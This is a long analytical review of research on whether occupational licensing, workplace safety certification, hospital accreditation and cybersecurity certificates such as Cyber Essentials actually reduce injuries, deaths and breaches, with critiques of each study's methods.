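A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing examined 12 studies, only two of which found that stricter licensing improved quality, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015). Brookings (2015) also reports little evidence of better quality, though most studies find effects on wages, employment and prices. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation, counted results from 19 studies. Three found that consumers did better, four found that they did worse, and 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020).

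These three counts overlap, so they are not independent findings. They also group precise estimates of no effect with studies too small to detect an effect. Furman (2016), who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Senate that most evidence shows no gain in quality, safety or health from stricter requirements, but that researchers had studied only a handful of them. He still thought the case for licensing pilots and doctors was sound, because a bad choice can do so much harm.

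That position is consistent because most of these studies compare strict licensing with lenient licensing and provide little evidence about having no licence at all. The midwifery study, which does examine introducing a licence where there was none, came out after both the White House review and the Mercatus count. The evidence is fairly good that tightening an existing licence usually does little for quality, but it doesn't show that licensing itself is useless.

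### Why a requirement can have no effect

The simplest explanation is that people already do almost everything the licence or certificate requires. A midwife who had never heard of antiseptics could learn a lot from one lesson, but candidates for a dental licence have already been through dental school. Failing a few more of them keeps out people who are probably only slightly worse than those who pass.

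A test can also measure the wrong skill. In the National Safety Council's survey, operators said certification had improved their confidence most in spotting hazards and reading load charts, and least in handling loads. A wind energy association told OSHA that some operators with NCCCO certificates were not truly qualified for the huge cranes used to build turbines.

Higher prices can cancel the safety gained from licensing. Suppose a service harms ten customers in every 1,000, and licensing reduces this to eight, but the higher price makes a tenth of customers do the job themselves. If 28 in 1,000 of those people come to harm, the overall rate is ten in 1,000 again, so the public is no safer even though the practitioners are. Hotz and Xiao's study of American child care, which Anderson and colleagues include in their review, found that regulation raised the quality of centres but reduced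 their number. Whether children were better off overall depends on who looked after those who lost a place.

Incumbents may also put in less effort once the law protects them from competition. This is hard to observe directly, and it would show up in most studies only as a smaller benefit than expected.

### What the favourable cases share

Midwives had little skill at the start, and safe practice was already known and easy to teach. One midwife was responsible for each birth, so improving her practice could directly save a life. Ontario's crane programme was similar in some ways, since it made operators train and then tested them in practice. The nursing-home rule had none of these advantages, because it added one qualified person to an organisation with many other staff and rules.

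Enforcement probably mattered as well. By many accounts, officials enforced midwifery laws more strictly in towns. Maternal deaths fell by about 9% there, compared with an estimated fall of under 4% in the countryside, which could have been due to chance.

Two favourable cases, one of them poorly controlled, are not enough to establish a rule, and common features are easy to find after the fact. Maternal deaths were also frequent enough for a 7% change to be detectable. A licence that prevented the same share of much rarer deaths might show no detectable effect. But the pattern makes sense, and it fits Bowblis and Smith's expectation that licensing has a larger effect where quality is otherwise unregulated.

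### Software engineers

Software engineering is an obvious candidate for licensing, since faulty software can kill people and customers can rarely judge it themselves. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing in 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable.

A national professional engineer examination in software followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, when the US had more than a million software developers. The council that ran it, NCEES, discontinued it after April 2019.

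Uptake was low mainly because most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. A developer at a software company could therefore do the same job with or without a licence, and few employers asked for one. The route to the licence also suited software work badly, because candidates normally began with a general engineering examination that had traditionally covered subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics.

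We can't tell from this whether licensed engineers write safer software, because there were far too few of them to compare. The association's objection seems to deserve more weight than the uptake figures. Midwifery instructors could be confident that teaching people to wash their hands and call a doctor would prevent deaths. Software engineers have useful practices, such as testing and code review, but in 1999 they had no similarly short list that an examiner could check and that would reliably prevent serious failures.

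## Do certified workplaces and accredited hospitals have fewer injuries and deaths?

An auditor certifying an organisation examines how managers plan and supervise dangerous work, but doesn't test the people who do it. Certification can therefore reduce injuries only if better management changes what happens on the shop floor or the ward.

The main workplace safety certificate used to be OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution published in 1999. ISO 45001 began to replace it in 2018. An applicant for OHSAS 18001 had to identify hazards, assess the risks, introduce controls and measure whether they worked. Like other management-system standards, it didn't require any particular injury rate. ISO 45001 is very similar but puts more emphasis on involving senior managers and workers.

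ISO 9001 covers quality, meaning whether a company can consistently supply what its customers ordered. It isn't designed to prevent injuries, though a plant that brings its processes under control may prevent some anyway. It is also far more common than OHSAS 18001. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports 56,251 OHSAS 18001 certificates worldwide in 2009, when the number of ISO 9001 certificates was passing a million.

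### The American injury records

The best evidence that a safety certificate reduces injuries comes from Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*. They matched records from some of the world's largest certification bodies to the injury figures that individual American workplaces reported to the government between 1995 and 2016.

Earlier researchers had often relied on managers' opinions of whether certification had helped, or had data only for whole companies in which some sites were certified and others weren't. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview with the chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety, gives some details of the 2021 draft. Ten certification bodies supplied the name, address and certification date of just over 1,300 American sites. The injury figures came from an annual government survey of nearly 230,000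 workplaces, which private employers must answer if selected.

Each year's survey covers only a sample of sites, so many certified sites did not have usable figures from both before and after certification. The analysis focused on roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. That is many more than in most earlier studies, but far too few to detect an effect on deaths.

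Viswanathan and colleagues tested for selection separately from treatment, by asking whether a site's injuries predicted that it would later get certified. In the draft, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting the standard within two years, and each more severe case with 36% lower odds. So safer sites were more likely to seek certification, even though the standard sets no limit on injuries.

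To estimate the effect of certification, the study matched each certified site with a similar one that never got certified, then compared how injuries changed at the two over several years. Certification reduced total injuries and illnesses by 20%. Cases in which the injured worker had to change jobs or go on restricted duties fell by 24%. In the draft, cases involving time away from work fell by 19%, but the estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise.

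### Could something else explain the 20%?

Matching and difference-in-differences can't rule out the effects of other changes at the certified sites around the time of certification. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for certification, replace old machines and retrain supervisors all in the same year. The injury survey doesn't record these changes, so a study would attribute any drop in injuries they caused to the certificate.

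A rebound from an unusually bad year is a less likely explanation for the American sites, because they had fewer injuries than their peers before certification. A return to normal would have made their record look worse.

Under-reporting is a more serious worry. Employers keep the injury records themselves, and GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not verify their accuracy. According to the bureau's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, some comparisons with workers' compensation records suggested that its injury survey misses 20% to 70% of cases, while other researchers concluded that it misses few. In one state the survey picked up at most about three-quarters of amputations, which should be among the hardest injuries to miss.

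Underreporting doesn't bias the result if sites keep recording the same share of their injuries. If every site records 70% of its injuries, a true fall of 20% still shows up as a fall of 20%. For underreporting to explain the whole result, certified sites would have had to start recording only 56% of their injuries while their matched partners continued to record 70%. That could happen if managers who have just won a certificate don't welcome reports that make it look undeserved. Workers can usually tell, and may report fewer injuries.

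The bias could equally go the other way, because the standard requires a site to record and investigate incidents. If certification raised the share of injuries a site records from 70% to 80%, a measured fall of 20% would mean that true injuries had fallen by 30%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found reason to think that some kinds of employer record injuries more completely than others, possibly because they know the rules better, but this doesn't tell us whether a site records a larger or smaller share of its injuries once it is certified.

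It seems unlikely that the certified sites reduced their count of injuries that cause time off by putting injured workers on light duties instead. The number of restricted-duty cases should then have risen, but it fell. It is harder to rule out that some sites handed dangerous jobs to contractors. Many employers interviewed by the bureau were unsure whether they were supposed to record contractors' injuries.

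The certification industry had an interest in the result. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports that the certifiers' own association contributed the certification data, and claims that the study "eliminates all doubt". That claim is too strong, for the reasons above, but the source of the data is not much of a reason to distrust the result, because the certifiers supplied names and dates while the injury figures came from the government. Some of the supposedly uncertified sites may have had certificates from other certifiers, which would make the measured effect too small. The ten large certifiers in the study may also be more careful than average, so the result may not extend to cheaper certifiers.

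### Other studies that follow workplaces over time

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, had earlier studied ISO 9001 using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Writing down procedures might help managers notice and eliminate dangerous ones, but it might also make jobs more repetitive and so cause more strain injuries. Injury rates declined slightly at companies that adopted the standard, but the total cost of injuries did not. Standardising work therefore doesn't seem to injure more people.

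Companies with ISO 9001 were also much less likely to go out of business, and the injury comparison covers only companies that survived. If the companies that failed were the more dangerous ones, leaving them out would have made the uncertified group look safer and hidden part of certification's benefit.

The result hardest to reconcile with the 20% estimate comes from Denmark, where researchers compared workplaces that got a safety certificate with 12,297 that did not. The risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the first group two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. A further fall of 20% would have brought the risk to about 31% below that of the other workplaces, which is outside the confidence interval of 3% to 25% below. Reportable accidents overall didn't fall relative to the other workplaces either.

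The Danish and American studies both show selection, meaning that safer workplaces are more likely to get certified, but they differ on the effect of certification itself. Timing might explain some of the difference. If a company starts improving three years before its audit, it will already look safer two years before, and a before-and-after comparison will mistake that improvement for selection. But management-system standards usually take six to 18 months to introduce, so timing probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Danish workplaces may also have had less left to fix, or the American estimate may be partly due to those new plant managers. Voluntary certification probably has a real effect that is smaller than 20% on average, but this is fairly uncertain.

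A much smaller study, *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017), is often cited as evidence that certification does nothing. It compared injury records from 1999 to 2009 at three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in one Iranian province. Injuries at one certified company fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees a year before certification to 4.9 afterwards. They barely changed at the other two certified companies, and there was no detectable effect across all six companies.

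Even the one apparent success is doubtful, because that company's injury rate had already fallen from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year it was certified. The two apparent failures don't show much either. Those companies each had about seven or eight injuries a year, so a 20% reduction would have meant only one or two fewer, and the study can't distinguish a benefit of that size from luck. The study is more useful for Ghahramani and Summala's suspicion about their own data, that companies may have deliberately left some injuries unregistered, especially after certification.

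### Why did certified Spanish firms report more deaths?

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey in which managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified, reported their accidents over the previous two years. Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but about 13 times as many fatal ones. In this simple comparison, only the difference in deaths was statistically significant.

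| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, all sectors | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious, all sectors | 0.803 | 1.268 |
| Fatal, all sectors | 0.586 | 0.046 |
| Minor, building | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Serious, building | 0.640 | 5.333 |
| Fatal, extraction and manufacturing | 2.071 | 0.034 |

Firms in dangerous sectors were more likely to be certified. About 45% of building firms in the survey held certificates, compared with 29% in public administration and education. Across 51 narrower sectors, the share of certified firms correlated with the rates of minor accidents (0.63) and serious accidents (0.62). Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues explain this as a search for legitimacy. Builders face more questions about safety from customers, regulators and the public than schools do, so they have more to gain from a certificate, even if it changes little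 in practice.

This can make a useless certificate look harmful. Suppose builders have 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and office firms have 30, whether certified or not. If there are equal numbers of each, and 45% of the builders and 30% of the office firms get certified, the certified firms will average 102 accidents and the uncertified ones 83. The certified firms look about 23% more dangerous only because more of them are builders. The same arithmetic can hide a benefit. Among Spanish builders, certified firms reported far fewer accidents than uncertified ones, and the difference shrinks when builders are mixed with everyone else. (Certified builders were also larger on average, and larger firms had fewer minor accidents per employee, so the certificate can't take all the credit for the gap within building.)

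However, the mix of sectors doesn't explain the difference in deaths between certified and uncertified firms. The share of certified firms in a sector was essentially unrelated to its rate of fatal accidents. The only sector with a significant difference in deaths was extraction and manufacturing, where the difference was between firms in the same broad sector.

Small numbers are a more likely explanation. The published rates are averages across firms, so a small firm counts as much as a large one. One death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 deaths per 1,000 employees. Eleven such firms among the 1,898 certified ones would produce the whole rate of 0.586, and three or four would account for the rate in extraction and manufacturing. A statistically significant difference can still depend on very few accidents, which might not have happened in a different survey year.

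Some of the data also look wrong. For "other social and personal activities", the overall rate of fatal accidents is 1.341, although the rates for certified and uncertified firms are 0.013 and zero. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The share of certified firms, 37%, is also surprisingly high. The survey covered about one in 200 Spanish companies with employees and counted 1,898 certified ones, when only about 56,000 certificates existed worldwide. It deliberately included many large firms, which are more likely to be certified, but some managers may still have reported a certificate they didn't have. Spanish law requires other safety audits that would be easy to confuse with it.

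Finally, the survey has no figures from before certification. Some firms may have sought the certificate because someone had died. That would be adverse selection, as described earlier, and LRQA mentions two other Spanish studies in which companies that chose certification had worse accident records at the time. Such a firm could improve a great deal and still have a worse record than firms that never sought certification.

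After adjustment for sector and size, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the differences between firms. For deaths they explained only 0.2%, so the Spanish figures don't show that certification causes deaths. The figures do show that the American pattern, in which the safer workplaces volunteer for certification, isn't universal. Buyers in Spain therefore have less reason than buyers in the United States to assume that a certified supplier was already safe before it was certified.

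### Complex and tightly coupled operations

An average effect could hide large benefits in some workplaces and none in others. Lo and colleagues tested whether the benefits are largest in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways operators don't foresee, and tightly coupled, so that a fault in one step spreads to the next before anyone can stop it. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that accidents are inevitable in such systems. A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can prevent these accidents through constant attention and good control of their processes. If certification improves that control, it might help most where Perrow's theory predicts the most accidents.

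Lo and colleagues followed 211 publicly listed American manufacturers from two years before their first OHSAS 18001 certificate to two years after. Safety at these firms improved relative to similar uncertified firms, and the gains were larger where operations were complex or tightly coupled. Adding measures of complexity to the model raised the share of variation in safety gains that it explained from about 7% to 26%.

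This is weak evidence that certificates can prevent catastrophes, because the study's measures don't closely match the concepts in the theory. "Safety" here means the number of violations that government inspectors recorded per 10,000 employees, so a firm's score could improve because it was inspected less often. Lo and colleagues measured complexity by research spending and by the number of employees relative to the firm's assets. By these measures, a garment maker with thousands of sewing machines could count as complex, while a refinery run by 50 people might not. The study treated low inventories as a sign of tight coupling, since a factory with few spare parts has little slack when a delivery is late. A second measure of coupling, how much inventories fluctuate, made no significant difference to safety.

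The control firms were also chosen for similar profitability, not similar safety records, because collecting violation records for every listed company would have been too much work. The improvement for the median firm rounded to zero, so a minority of firms accounted for most of the gain. The finding is a reason to study certification in complex plants more closely, but it isn't evidence that certification prevents the kind of accident Perrow wrote about.

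Violations fell mainly in the two years before firms received the certificate. The further change afterwards was small and could have been due to chance. Sales growth, however, picked up only after firms were certified. We would expect this pattern if having to list their hazards for the audit teaches firms how to make their workplaces safer, while the certificate itself mainly impresses customers.

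### ISO 45001

Viswanathan and colleagues think their result is promising for ISO 45001, since the new standard grew out of the old one. The standard's writers intended its extra requirements to improve safety further, but in the LRQA interview the chair of ISO's committee called it "speculation" whether they do.

Direct evidence on the new standard is much weaker so far. *Enhancing OSH Performance* compares figures that 100 large organisations published in their own sustainability reports. Certified organisations reported 2.29 recordable injuries per million hours worked, 78% fewer than the 10.4 reported by uncertified ones. That difference is about four times as large as the American estimate for OHSAS 18001.

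There are good reasons not to believe this result. The comparison doesn't adjust for industry or country, so it could be between certified banks and uncertified mines, and it has no figures from before certification. The injury rates also look odd. Injuries serious enough to cause lost time were about half as common at certified organisations (1.16 per million hours against 2.21), but they made up about half of all recorded injuries there, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Either certified organisations are much better at preventing minor injuries than serious ones, or they leave more of the minor ones unrecorded.

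The same study reports 11 deaths at certified organisations and 45 at uncertified ones, but does not give the number of workers at either. It also includes a survey advertised on LinkedIn, in which 91 of 151 respondents believed that certified organisations were safer. These results add little to the findings of the OHSAS 18001 studies. Repeating the American study with newer injury records would be very informative, and enough years have passed since 2018 to attempt it.

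### Accredited hospitals

Studies of hospitals include enough deaths to analyse, unlike studies of workplaces. In the United States, a hospital that wants to treat Medicare patients can either be accredited by a private body, usually the Joint Commission, or be inspected by its state government. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups using about 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals.

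Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals under state review. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, but the difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Lam and colleagues had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes. Among surgical patients, 2.4% died in both groups. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were a little less likely to be readmitted (22.4% against 23.2%), while patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-reviewed hospitals. Death rates did not differ significantly between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its smaller competitors.

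A difference of four deaths per 1,000 medical patients would matter if accreditation caused it, since it is about as large as the gap in death rates between patients of doctors with the highest and lowest examination scores. But hospitals choose which route to take, and those under state review tend to be small and rural, so much of the difference could reflect the kind of hospital. The study also compares accreditation with state inspection against the government's own standards, rather than with no oversight. The null result for surgery may therefore mean only that private and public inspection have about the same effect, and it doesn't show whether either reduces deaths.

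### What happens while the inspectors are there

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoided the problem of choice by comparing Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive without notice and usually stay for several days. The hospital has the same buildings, mostly the same staff and the same accreditation throughout. The timing of patients' heart attacks doesn't depend on when inspectors visit, and the two groups of patients were very similar.

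Barnett and colleagues studied 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or just over one death per 1,000 admissions, with a confidence interval (0.01 to 0.22 points) that only just excludes zero. As a check, they assigned inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the falls from random dates. At major teaching hospitals the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The relative reduction after adjustment was about 6%, although that estimate is quite imprecise.

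Staff apparently already knew how to save a few more patients than they usually did, since they are unlikely to have learned new medicine or received new equipment in the week of an inspection. The study doesn't show what they did differently. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, and specific measures of safety, such as certain infections and avoidable complications, didn't change detectably. Perhaps staff were more careful with routine tasks, or senior doctors spent more time on the wards.

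The fall in deaths was temporary, which suggests that it came from closer attention or fear of a bad report rather than from teaching. If accreditation had taught staff safer procedures, the effect should have lasted after the inspectors left. Although a hospital is accredited all year, it seems to be safest during the few days when someone is checking. A certifier who wanted more of this effect would have to visit more often, or at least less predictably, and the effect might well fade if staff got used to inspectors.

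It also suggests a problem for audits that clients know about in advance, which is usual for management-system certificates. If organisations change their behaviour within days when inspectors arrive unannounced, they can presumably change it in time for a scheduled visit. The auditor would then certify the organisation for the rest of the year based on behaviour that is better than usual.

Checks can have longer-lasting effects. OSHA used to target workplaces for inspection when their reported injury rate passed a cutoff. Among workplaces near the cutoff, inspections reduced injuries that caused time off, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20%, and the effect was clearest in manufacturing. This reduction is similar to the American estimate for OHSAS 18001. But OSHA inspectors could impose fines, and they chose workplaces with bad safety records, whereas most of the certified American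 sites had volunteered and had good records.

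## Do cybersecurity certificates reduce breaches?

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard for information security, as ISO 45001 is for workplace safety. It includes a long list of possible safeguards, but a company may leave out any that it can justify as unnecessary. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different defences.

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, requires every applicant to take the same five measures: use firewalls, configure devices securely (by changing default passwords, for example), limit what each user can access, protect against malware, and install security updates promptly. At the basic level, an organisation fills in a questionnaire about these measures, its board signs the answers, and a certification body reviews them. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent technical test. Both certificates last a year.

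The five controls came from a study of real attacks. According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), a forerunner of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of these controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Because the scheme names its controls, researchers can study whether the controls stop attacks separately from whether certification leads organisations to adopt them.

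### Do the five controls stop attacks?

For *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues randomly chose 200 of the 10,488 software vulnerabilities that a public database had recorded over two years. They then studied the networks, settings and working practices of four small firms: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would block each vulnerability that applied to a firm, working on paper rather than by carrying out attacks.

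Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would have fully blocked 95 of these (69%), partly blocked 40 (29%), and had no effect on the other two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have stayed exposed to attack until the software's maker released a fix.

The UK government's summary of this research is more favourable. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites the team's original 2015 report as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. That figure seems to include vulnerabilities that were only partly mitigated. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) cites the same report as showing that the controls completely mitigated 131 of 200 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds.

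Such and colleagues also assumed that firms followed the guidelines almost perfectly, and they left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks. Badva and colleagues' own study fills some of these gaps because it started from real breaches. A security company gave them reports on 45 incidents, including nine ransomware attacks. For each incident, they diagrammed the steps that led to the breach and marked where a control could have interrupted them.

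In 25 of the 45 cases, the five controls alone could have stopped the attack at the lowest level of its first phase. For the whole first phase, this fell to 17 cases, and the other 28 needed both the five controls and extra measures. Monitoring and staff training were the most widely useful extras, and could have helped in 26 and 23 incidents respectively. Backups also help ransomware victims recover, but the scheme covers only prevention.

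The two studies differ on how useful updates are. Installing them was the most useful control in Such and colleagues' assessment, but it was relevant to only 19 of the 45 real breaches in the other study, while firewalls and secure configuration were relevant to 39 each. This is probably because Such and colleagues started with a list of software flaws, which updates fix. Many real attackers instead start by sending an employee a convincing email.

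Badva and colleagues' study probably overstates how well the controls work, because it judges them in hindsight. It is easy to find a control that would have blocked the route an attacker took, but the attacker might then have tried another. Even so, the controls seem to work well against the simple attacks they were designed for, and to be enough on their own in perhaps 40–55% of the breaches in this sample.

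### The 92% figure

As Britain's cyber security minister, Clark made a much stronger claim in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), saying that the government "can now prove" that the scheme improves security, because certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their insurance.

According to Anne W., the figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance that accompanies the certificate. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, states in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that to get this cover, an organisation must be based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, have turnover below £20 million, certify the whole organisation and opt in. The policy pays up to £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically.

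An earlier version of the figure, 80%, came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate, according to DSIT. Using the same policy makes the comparison fairer, because it should cover the same events in both groups. The 92% figure presumably compares similar groups, but neither Clark nor Anne W describes the comparison group, gives the number of claims, or mentions any adjustment for size, industry or previous breaches.

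There are several reasons to expect fewer claims from certificate holders even if the certificate did nothing:

- Someone who pays for cyber insurance probably does so because they think they might need it. Certificate holders get theirs at no extra cost, so the group includes many organisations that wouldn't have bought any.
- Free cover is easy to forget about. An organisation that forgets it has a policy won't claim on it.
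- Some holders have a second policy with higher limits, and IASME warns that they can't claim on both. They may well claim on the better one.
- The policy requires holders to keep installing updates. An organisation that has stopped doing so may not bother to claim.
- Careful organisations may be more likely to get certified, as the safer American workplaces were.

These differences would have to be large to explain the whole gap, though. Suppose 10 in 1,000 uncertified policyholders make a claim each year, so a rate 92% lower is 0.8 in 1,000. If certified organisations would have had half as many breaches anyway, and claimed for only half of those, we would expect 2.5 claims per 1,000 even if the certificate had no effect. The remaining fall, from 2.5 to 0.8, would still be 68%. But 0.8 in 1,000 is only eight claims among 10,000 policies, so a few more or fewer would change the percentage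 noticeably.

The figure's rapid rise is another reason for doubt. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) said that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim. A year later the figure was 80%, and by October 2024 it was 92%. Certified organisations' claim rate therefore fell from 40% to 8% of the comparison group's, a fivefold drop in about two years. The basic set of controls stayed the same, so the certificate seems unlikely to have become that much more effective. It is more likely that the mix of policyholders changed, that the insurer changed its method, or that there were few enough claims for chance to matter.

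The government can't easily check whether certification reduces breaches. In December 2025, a minister told Parliament that the government knows which organisations are certified but holds no data on whether they reported a cyber incident (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025). In an older answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the government said it did not hold the number of insurance payouts either, because the insurance was a commercial arrangement.

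Official wording also tends to blur the difference between holding the certificate and having the controls. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) attributes the 92% to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". But some uncertified organisations have the controls too. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses said they had all five, many times the share that held a certificate. Including uncertified organisations that have the controls in the comparison group would make the controls look less effective than they are.

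The 92% figure is therefore decent evidence that certificate holders make fewer claims, but weak evidence about how many breaches the certificate prevents, so Clark's word "prove" is much too strong.

### What certified organisations say

The 2024 evaluation didn't measure breaches, though doing so could have settled some of this. DSIT explains that successful attacks may be rare at any one organisation and that victims may not want to disclose them. The evaluators instead surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. They considered measuring organisations before certification and again at least a year later, but chose the survey partly because it was quicker.

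The two groups are hard to compare. Certification bodies forwarded the survey to their own clients, and nobody knows how many received it. The evaluators recruited most of the other group by phone, with a response rate of 6%. They weighted this group to resemble the first in size and location, but didn't match individual organisations.

Certificate holders rated, from 1 to 10, how fully they would have adopted each control without certification. The averages were 9.2 for firewalls, 9.1 for malware protection and 8.4 for each of the other three. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that certification added little, but DSIT plausibly notes that people may overestimate what they would have done anyway. About half of the 33 certificate holders interviewed in a follow-up said the process had revealed weaknesses. One large company found 500–600 machines near the end of their supported life and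 said that nobody would have been watching them otherwise.

Among certificate holders, 97% were confident that they were protected against a common, unsophisticated attack, as were 92% of organisations that had never held a certificate. DSIT suggests that the organisations without certificates are probably overconfident, yet it treats the certificate holders' confidence as evidence that the scheme works. In both groups, confidence is weak evidence of protection.

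Only 16% of certificate holders said their main reason for first getting certified was to improve security. For 35% it was a contract requirement, which DSIT attributes to the government's rule that suppliers handling sensitive or personal information must be certified. Another 17% said a customer required it, and 19% wanted to reassure customers.

An organisation that certifies only to win a contract may do the minimum, and a few interviewees called the scheme a "tick-box" exercise. But it is also less likely that such an organisation certified because it was already careful. Comparing suppliers just inside and just outside the government's rule might therefore separate the effect of certification from existing differences between organisations quite well, much as the change in the rules for internists' certificates did.

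### Why better-protected firms report more attacks

Certificate holders report more attacks than other organisations. In a survey that DSIT cites, 50% of them said that someone had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. DSIT attributes this to certification making people better at noticing attacks. Another possibility is that organisations seek certification because they are attractive targets or have already been attacked. For Cyber Essentials, being an attractive target seems the more likely reason, since hardly any certificate holders said they sought certification mainly because of a previous incident.

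The same problem affects research on the controls themselves. Firms often buy better security after a breach, so a survey that records security and breaches at the same time will show more breaches at the better-protected firms. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues avoided this problem using an Israeli government survey. Firms were legally required to respond, and 2,020 of the 2,500 that received the survey did.

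Gandal and colleagues picked out six of the survey's 20 precautions as basic and fairly easy to adopt: a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. Firms with all six were about ten percentage points *more* likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year than similar firms without them.

To find the effect of the precautions, Gandal and colleagues needed an instrumental variable, something that makes firms more likely to take precautions but has no other connection with whether they report an attack. They used a guidance document of more than 140 pages that Israel's cyber directorate had issued in June 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew about it, 384 said they had fully implemented it. The researchers treat this answer as a sign of vigilance. A vigilant firm probably took its precautions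 before 2019–2020, the period the survey asked about, and not in response to an attack during it.

The raw percentages fit this idea.

| Share of firms that dealt with an attack | Fully implemented the guidance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with all six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Firms without all six | 38% | 41% |

The 65% group probably includes many firms that added their precautions after an attack. Among firms without all six precautions, implementing the guidance made little difference.

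After adjustment for size, revenue, industry and internet use, firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions. The published results also imply that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have dealt with an attack. If the precautions caused all of that difference, having all six would reduce the chance of an attack by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, which were large, had high revenue and used cloud services and e-commerce, the chance would fall from 80% to 42%.

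That is a very large effect, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81 points fewer to five points more. The *p*-value is 0.09, so the result is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold or in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that precautions make things worse.

The method also assumes that vigilance affects attacks only through the six precautions, which seems doubtful. A vigilant firm might also train its staff better or respond faster to a suspicious email, and the calculation would count that benefit as an effect of the precautions. If the precautions accounted for only half of the 5.8 points, their effect would be 19 points instead of 38. Managers who want to impress the government might also overstate their compliance and understate their attacks.

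Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that their instrument is imperfect, but they conclude that their estimate is probably conservative. They worry about a bias in the other direction, since some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are. I am less confident that the estimate is conservative, because the two biases oppose each other and nobody knows which is larger.

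The survey also counted both successful breaches and attempts, as long as the firm had to deal with them. Only about 10% of the firms that had dealt with an attack reported any harm, so the researchers couldn't study harm. The study is fairly good evidence that basic precautions reduce attacks, but poor evidence of how much. It didn't test certificates directly, because the firms reported for themselves which precautions they had taken.

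### What is known about ISO/IEC 27001

There is much less evidence on ISO/IEC 27001. Gandal and colleagues' literature review mentions two studies of its effects. Toftegaard (2022) found mixed results for the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that shares did worse than expected when companies became compliant with the standard. But share prices are very weak evidence about breaches, since investors may have disliked the cost or taken the news as a sign of trouble. Any extra sales from a certificate are also weak evidence, because customers may value it whether or not it makes their data safer.

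Nobody seems to have published a study comparing companies' breaches before and after ISO/IEC 27001 certification, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with injuries for the workplace safety standard. We therefore don't know whether the certification reduces breaches.

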